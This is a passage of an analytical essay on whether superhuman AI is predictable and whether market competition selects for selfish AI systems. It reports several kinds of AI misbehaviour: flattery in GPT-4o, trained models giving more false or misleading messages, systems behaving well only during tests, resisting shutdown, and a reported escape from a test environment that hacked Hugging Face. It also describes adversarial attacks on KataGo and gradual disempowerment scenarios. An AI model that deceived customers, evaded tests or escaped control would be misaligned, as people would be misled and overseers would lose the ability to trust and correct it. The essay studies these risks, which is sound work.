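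In *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) apply the comparison to a conflict between people and AI. They expect a superintelligence to win as easily as modern programs beat the best human chess players.

Luck plays little part in chess, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. One response to *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argues that when the world is very uncertain, an advantage in intelligence may show only on average over a long time. Suppose the better player has a 55% chance of winning each round. They will win a best-of-1,001 match more than 99.9% of the time, but a best-of-101 match only about 84% of the time. To predict who would win one decisive conflict, you would need to know whether it was more like a long match or a single round.

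### Knowing the goal

One reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that predicting results without predicting actions is not strange. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. This is true, but you have to know the target and have reason to think that the system can reach it. Yudkowsky's passenger knows that the driver wants to get to the airport and that the driver knows the way.

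An AI's target is harder to know than a market's. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains that two minds very good at prediction will tend to agree, because they are predicting the same world. Two minds equally good at getting what they want may still want opposite things, like generals on opposite sides of a war. If you knew only that an AI was far more capable than you, you could predict that its forecasts would be accurate, but not what it would try to do.

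This also creates a version of the joint-hypothesis problem. If you know a chess program is trying to win and it gives up its queen for no obvious reason, it has either made a mistake or found something you missed. If you didn't know its goal, it might also be trying to lose or to prolong the game. Almost anything an agent does is an efficient way to achieve some goal, so you can test whether it is instrumentally efficient only if you also assume something about its goals.

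### What corrects the errors of a single system?

Markets become efficient through competition rather than the brilliance of their traders. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that competition has this effect because traders who spot a wrong price can usually profit by correcting it.

A single AI has no such traders inside it, and in this respect it is more like a company. Arbital argues that companies are not superintelligences, because they often make mistakes that outsiders can see. A company's share price may jump when it fires its chief executive, because many investors had known for years that the company was making a mistake. They could sell their shares, but they couldn't make money by correcting the mistake. Someone who noticed an error in an AI's plan usually couldn't make money by correcting it either.

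Training can replace some of this outside correction, but it can also create predictable errors. Suppose developers reward an AI in proportion to the probability it gave to the correct answer. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, an honest forecast of 80% earns an average of 0.68, while a forecast of 100% earns 0.80. The AI will learn to exaggerate, and anyone who knows how it was trained can predict that it will be overconfident, even if it knows far more than they do. As the supplement explains, developers avoid this by basing the reward on the logarithm of the probability. But they can score an AI's answers this way only when they know what happened.

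A superintelligence might also correct itself, and one comment on the Arbital article offers a proof that it would. The proof assumes that a superintelligence would correct any bias it knew about, and that it is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. If people could predict an error, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it.

The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. A system can be better at finding errors overall without finding every error that others can find. A professional editor will catch more mistakes in a manuscript than its author will, but the author may still notice a misspelled name that the editor missed. A sensible system would also stop looking for errors when further checking was no longer worth the time and computing power. Grossman and Stiglitz's traders stop buying information for the same reason.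 A superintelligence might still leave very few errors that people could find, especially where mistakes would have serious consequences for it, but this depends on how it works and doesn't follow from the definition.

### Blind spots in superhuman programs

Game-playing programs are a useful test because they are already far better than people in one domain. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a chess position in which White has extra pieces but can't do anything with them. A person can see that the game will be a draw because Black can keep moving the king. Stockfish's evaluation has White clearly winning until the game nears the 50-move limit, when the game counts as a draw. Stockfish is therefore not epistemically efficient relative to ordinary players in positions like this, even though it would beat any of them in a normal game.

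A blind spot in Go programs was more serious because it made them lose games. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. Amateurs could beat their program, but it won nearly all its games against KataGo. Its most important trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then surround the ring itself. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. A strong amateur on the research team learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat a program based on KataGo.

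The researchers and KataGo's developers then tried to fix the problem. In 2024, the researchers reported on three defenses: training KataGo on examples of the attack, training it against a series of new attackers, and building a Go program with a different kind of neural network. These defenses helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against each defended program.

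KataGo's mistake lasted longer than a similar one probably would in a busy market, where trading on a wrong price helps correct it. A fixed copy of KataGo does not learn from its losses, so the same trick can beat it repeatedly.

Yudkowsky's definitions can accommodate this because they are relative to an observer. For years, KataGo's opponents did not know about the trick, so KataGo may have been close to efficient relative to them. It was not efficient relative to people who had a program to search for its weaknesses. A defender could also plausibly reply that a more general intelligence would notice that it kept losing in the same way and work out why, but KataGo's skill at Go isn't evidence for that additional claim.

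### AI forecasters and prediction markets

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because AI systems and markets can answer the same questions. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 1 if an event happens, so a price of 0.60 is roughly a forecast of 60%.

Comparing the accuracy of a market and an AI doesn't show whether one is efficient relative to the other. Suppose that for a large group of events, the market's forecast is 60% and the AI's is 80%, and 70% of the events happen. Both forecasts are off by 10 percentage points, and anyone who looked at both could predict the direction of each one's error. If 60% of the events had happened instead, the AI's forecasts would have added nothing to the market's. A fair test is therefore whether combining the two forecasts is more accurate than using one alone.

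In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues tested a forecasting system that used language models and searched for news before answering. On average, it was nearly as accurate as the combined forecasts of people on forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Combining the system's forecasts with the people's was slightly more accurate than using the people's alone, so the system could predict some of their errors despite being less accurate overall.

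Language models have become much stronger since then, and a newer one might beat the same crowd easily. But it could still lack information that some traders have, in which case the market price would help predict its errors. Its lead might also be temporary, because if anyone could run the model and trade on its forecasts, prices would soon reflect them.

### How much efficiency does the argument need?

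Efficiency requires a much larger gap in ability than winning does. A chess player rated 400 points above you should score about 91% against you, but will sometimes make a mistake that you recognize. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another part of the book's supplement, says that a player is efficient relative to you only when the gap is so large that, if one of their moves looks bad to you, you should doubt your own judgment rather than the move.

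A critic in the comments on the Arbital article argues that this standard is too high to be useful. The critic says that an AI could transform the economy or become dangerous while still being worse than people at some things, and that nothing important changes when it becomes better at the last of them. In reply, another commenter concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defends the concept mainly as an answer to people who predict that a very capable AI will do something they themselves can see is foolish.

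The critic's point fits the evidence from games. Stockfish and KataGo both make errors that people can predict, and both still beat almost everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore argue that a superintelligence would probably win a conflict with people without showing that it would be efficient in every domain.

A single blind spot could still matter a great deal to people hoping to control a superintelligence. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's blind spot by training their program against a copy of it over a huge number of games. Losing those games did them no harm, and KataGo did not change its play in response. With a superintelligence, failed attempts to find a weakness might do harm, and the system might change its behavior in response to them.

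## Does competition tell us what AI systems will be like?

People who can't follow an AI system's reasoning might still predict what such systems will be like by asking which ones get copied and which get dropped. Alchian predicted the spread of machine bakeries this way, without knowing what any baker was thinking. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) similarly argues that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to build unselfish ones.

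A better-known argument for a similar conclusion is that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) finds it strange that people who worry about AI overlook evolution, a proven way of producing selfish creatures.

### Three conditions for natural selection

Hendrycks takes his conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection occurs in any population with:

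- Variation: its members differ from one another.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differences in fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

These conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to products. After Internet Explorer lost users to Chrome, for example, Microsoft later built a browser on the same open-source code as Chrome. AI systems appear to meet all three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers build new models from old ones or reuse the same data and methods, and customers adopt some models more than others.

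Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behavior that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. Suppose one company tells its AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes earn more, and other companies may copy it. An agent that is hard to switch off will also tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off. Human supervisors might prevent this, but Hendrycks expects companies to cut back on supervision after supervisors have found nothing wrong for months.

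Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, which taught itself by playing millions of games, was stronger and could learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. This shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that they will end up with selfish systems, since AlphaZero did what its developers wanted.

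Meeting the three conditions also doesn't determine which traits will spread. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how a trait changes in a population:

change in average trait = (covariance of trait and growth ÷ average growth) + average change during copying

The covariance is positive if members with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term accounts for any difference between a copy and its original.

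Suppose half of all AI sales agents mislead customers in 2% of conversations and half do so in 6%, so the average is 4%. Each of the more misleading agents leaves 1.1 copies in the next generation, and each of the others leaves 0.9. The average then rises to 4.2%. But if developers retrain every copy and cut its rate by a tenth, the average falls to about 3.8%. Any cut of more than about 5% would outweigh the market's selection for misleading agents. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold whether the average rises or falls.

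### Automation without a culprit

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes processes that reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. It doesn't matter who is in front, and if one person gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up.

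In Critch's more worrying example, companies automate their work, starting with managers in one version and engineers in another. Either way, companies that are slow to automate fall behind, and the automated ones increasingly trade with each other. By the time people realize that these companies no longer serve them, it is too late to stop the companies. The companies eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

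Critch argues that making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, would not be enough to prevent this outcome, so he would also try to reduce the competitive pressure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, suggests looking first at the market's structure, including whether it has monopolies, unions and effective regulation, and then at what particular firms do.

Competition explains why the companies in this story automate, but not why they stop serving people. A fully automated company could be just as efficient and still pay its profits to human shareholders, who would want drinking water. Critch explains why the companies stop serving people by also assuming that their real objectives are opaque products of their AI's training. That may be true, but it is a claim about how developers train AI, and it doesn't follow from how markets behave.

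*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI ever seeks power. It notes that the economy serves people partly because it depends on them. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the US economy, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. If AI does that work more cheaply, companies that keep human staff or wait for human approval will lose business to those that don't. Workers will then have less income and less to gain from striking. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI companies will also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

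Kulveit and colleagues write that people might stay rich, through shares or government payments, while controlling a shrinking part of the economy. In a more severe outcome, AI companies might outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities in a rich economy.

The first step of this argument resembles Alchian's wage example and is the most secure. If AI can do a job for less, companies that use it will tend to grow, whatever their managers believe. The later steps depend on who owns the AI companies and what governments do with their taxes, and competition doesn't determine either. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power.

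### A society of copied minds

The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, uses competition to predict a future society in much more detail. He imagines that people can scan a human brain and run a copy of it, called an em, on a computer. He usually assumes competitive markets and little regulation.

Suppose the hardware for an em costs 10 a day to rent, and a job pays 100 a day. Anyone who can copy a qualified em will profit by making another, until the extra workers push pay down close to 10. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 people have been scanned and are competing for jobs. Strict worldwide limits on copying could prevent this, but he thinks they would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

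Hanson also predicts that most wages will go to ems copied from the 1,000 most productive people, and that these ems may work 12 hours a day. He expects them to tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, married and religious, because he thinks such people are more productive. According to a 2016 critique on Econlib, employers with so much choice would instead copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. This would reverse much of the detail in Hanson's account.

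The objection doesn't affect his prediction about wages, which depends mostly on how cheap copying is. Predictions about character are less secure because they depend on what employers want and whom they can copy. The critique predicts selfless workers and Hendrycks predicts selfish agents, though both start from intense competition. The critique assumes that employers get the workers they choose, while Hendrycks expects the spread of agents whose traits nobody wanted.

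### Are developers like dog breeders?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich object to Hendrycks mainly on the grounds that humans choose which AI systems get made. Dogs meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't let them breed. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing with other models in the wild.

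Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably become selfish if they went feral, meaning that they copied themselves and competed for resources without human control. They also acknowledge that a bred system isn't necessarily safe, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI to kill.

Hendrycks could reply that breeders compete too, and that a careful one may lose to a careless one. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines also compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

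They accept that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works. Plane crashes are also widely reported, whereas a customer whom an AI has subtly misled may never find out, and so can't punish the company responsible.

People who breed AI systems may also be selecting for the wrong traits. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution* (2026), distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that breeding made animals easier to control, whereas selecting AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people and escaping. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) also quotes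 them as saying that developers, platforms and users all select for different things, and that markets can reward speed over safety.

Boudry responds that breeders are still breeders even when thousands of them work without coordinating, and that chess programs have become far better than people without becoming harder to control. If someone designs an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from a human desire for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

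The chess comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves. The cigarette comparison allows for much of what Müller and colleagues fear, since a harmful product can spread, but tobacco companies never lost control of their cigarettes. An agent that deceives customers may earn money for its owner, while one that defies its owner usually costs money. Competition between companies is therefore a clear reason to expect selfishness toward customers. To expect selfishness toward owners as well, Hendrycks has to assume that owners won't notice it or can't afford to remove it.

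Owners might fail to notice dangerous behavior because of how they test for it. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control favors whatever evades it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. Suppose 990 dangerous systems misbehave openly and ten more behave well during tests. If a test catches 99% of the first group and half of the second, about ten of the first and five of the second remain, so the evasive systems' share rises from 1% to about a third.

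| | Openly dangerous | Dangerous but hide it | Share that hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 990 | 10 | 1% |
| After one test | 10 | 5 | 34% |
| After two tests | 0.1 | 2.5 | 96% |

The tests remove nearly all the dangerous systems, but the few that remain are mostly the kind the tests are worst at catching. If developers build the next generation from these systems, the problem could grow. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already somewhat selfish, so this process can't explain where the trait came from. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and reversing it.

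The two sides continued the argument in the journal PNAS. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appealed to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answered that caution can also do harm, as when countries suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots even though COVID itself caused far more of them. He still supports their proposal to ban releasing self-replicating AI. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't do much with the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds.

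A reader of Boudry's essay thinks the distinction is already breaking down, citing an incident in which an AI system running on OpenAI models escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Such an escape is a serious failure of control, but a feral population would also have to copy itself, with variations, for many generations.

### What customers select for

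El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train AI to win customers. They used two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In the sales test, a model wrote competing pitches for each of 1,024 electronics products. Another model, playing 20 different customers, chose between the pitches, and the researchers trained the first model on the winning pitches. They did the same with statements by election candidates and with social media posts about news stories.

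They then compared each trained model with its original version on new products, candidates and stories. The table shows results for a version of the training in which models also learned to predict the audience's comments. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of the time.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
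| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became more misleading in five of the six cases, despite instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed the stated death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also found more populist language in the election statements and more encouragement of harmful behavior in the social media posts.

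The increases were mostly small in absolute terms, and they weren't closely related to success. Qwen's sales pitches became about 40% more likely to mislead but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Some of the added falsehoods may therefore be a side effect of further training rather than something the audience rewarded. Comparing the trained models with the originals can't separate the two causes.

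The audience was also simulated. El and Zou did show pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925 (56%). This confirms that the training made the pitches more persuasive, but it doesn't show that people preferred the misleading ones.

This was breeding, because the researchers controlled every step, yet they still got a trait they had told the models to avoid. Boudry and Friederich are right that human selection differs from blind evolution, but people who select for one trait can get another along with it.

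Something similar happened to a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it, although some expert testers had felt it was slightly off.

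Hendrycks had predicted this kind of trait, arguing that systems could spread by appearing useful without being useful. Customers' immediate reactions favored the flattering version, but the developer then removed it because of public complaints and its own judgment. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition is now improving AI's behavior, since newer models score better on alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as people want. Higher scores are encouraging, but a model that had learned to recognize tests would also score well.

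### When governments set the terms

Customers are only one of the groups that determine which AI systems spread. Investors can keep a developer in business for years while it loses money, and governments can remove a model that customers want. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Someone who had studied only what customers wanted would not have predicted this withdrawal, which lasted until July 1.

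Governments could also change how fast selection works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He would also require outside testing and let the government block risky training.

How long selection takes depends on how quickly one generation replaces another. Inefficient factories can survive for decades, but Hendrycks argues that AI could go through many generations in minutes. Suppose 1% of agents have a harmful trait and spread 5% faster per generation than the rest. They would make up half of all agents after about 94 generations. That would take about three months with a new generation every day, but about 23 years with one every 90 days, which would give developers much more time to notice and remove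 the trait.

Amodei's proposal would slow the development of new frontier models, but not changes to the instructions companies give their agents. A company can change these instructions in an afternoon, and other companies can copy the most profitable ones. Harmful instructions could therefore spread quickly even if the underlying models changed slowly.

### What is there to select, and what gets passed on?

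Very few companies train the strongest models, and they learn from each other, so there may be few basic designs for competition to select from. With so few competitors, success may also depend little on serving customers well. Schaffer showed that a firm with market power can survive by hurting its rivals more than itself. By contrast, thousands of companies write instructions for their own agents. Competition is therefore a better guide to how companies will use AI than to the character of the underlying models.

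A trait also has to carry over from one generation to the next. Hendrycks notes that developers reuse data and methods even when they train a new model from scratch. But Boudry, quoting the AI researcher Eric Drexler, points out that selection then acts on parts of systems and on training methods, and no whole system has to fight for survival. This resembles Nelson and Winter's theory of firms, in which routines are what persist. If training on user ratings wins customers, other developers may adopt the method, and flattery will spread even if nobody copies a flattering model.

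Successful training methods would pass on a habit of resisting shutdown in this way only if they tended to produce it. Inheritance would be more direct if AI systems designed and trained their own successors, as Hendrycks expects they eventually will. Boudry and Friederich reply that such systems would plan their own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But planned evolution could still be bad for people if the systems planning it were already selfish.

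### When success changes the conditions

Among Blume and Easley's bread and butter firms, the best way to survive can depend on which other firms have survived. Similarly, the profits of the models in Lee's pricing experiment depended on which other models they faced.

Deception could limit its own spread for this reason. Suppose customers start checking what sales agents tell them once more than one in ten is misleading them. While deceptive agents are rare, nobody checks and they do well. When they become more common than that, customers catch them and buy elsewhere. The share of deceptive agents would then settle at around one in ten, even though they spread faster than honest ones at first. If customers couldn't check, deceptive agents would keep spreading.

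Companies that succeed through automation can also weaken the limits on their own growth. In one version of Critch's story, countries with looser rules attract automated companies and grow rich, and stricter countries then have to relax their rules or fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing workers to spend some of the profit influencing governments and public opinion.

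People already disagree about whether this is happening. Axios reported in *AI Leaders Beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. If Sacks is right, the companies already ahead would decide what their competitors must do to survive. Without such rules, customers would largely make that decision, and they seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o when they first tried it.
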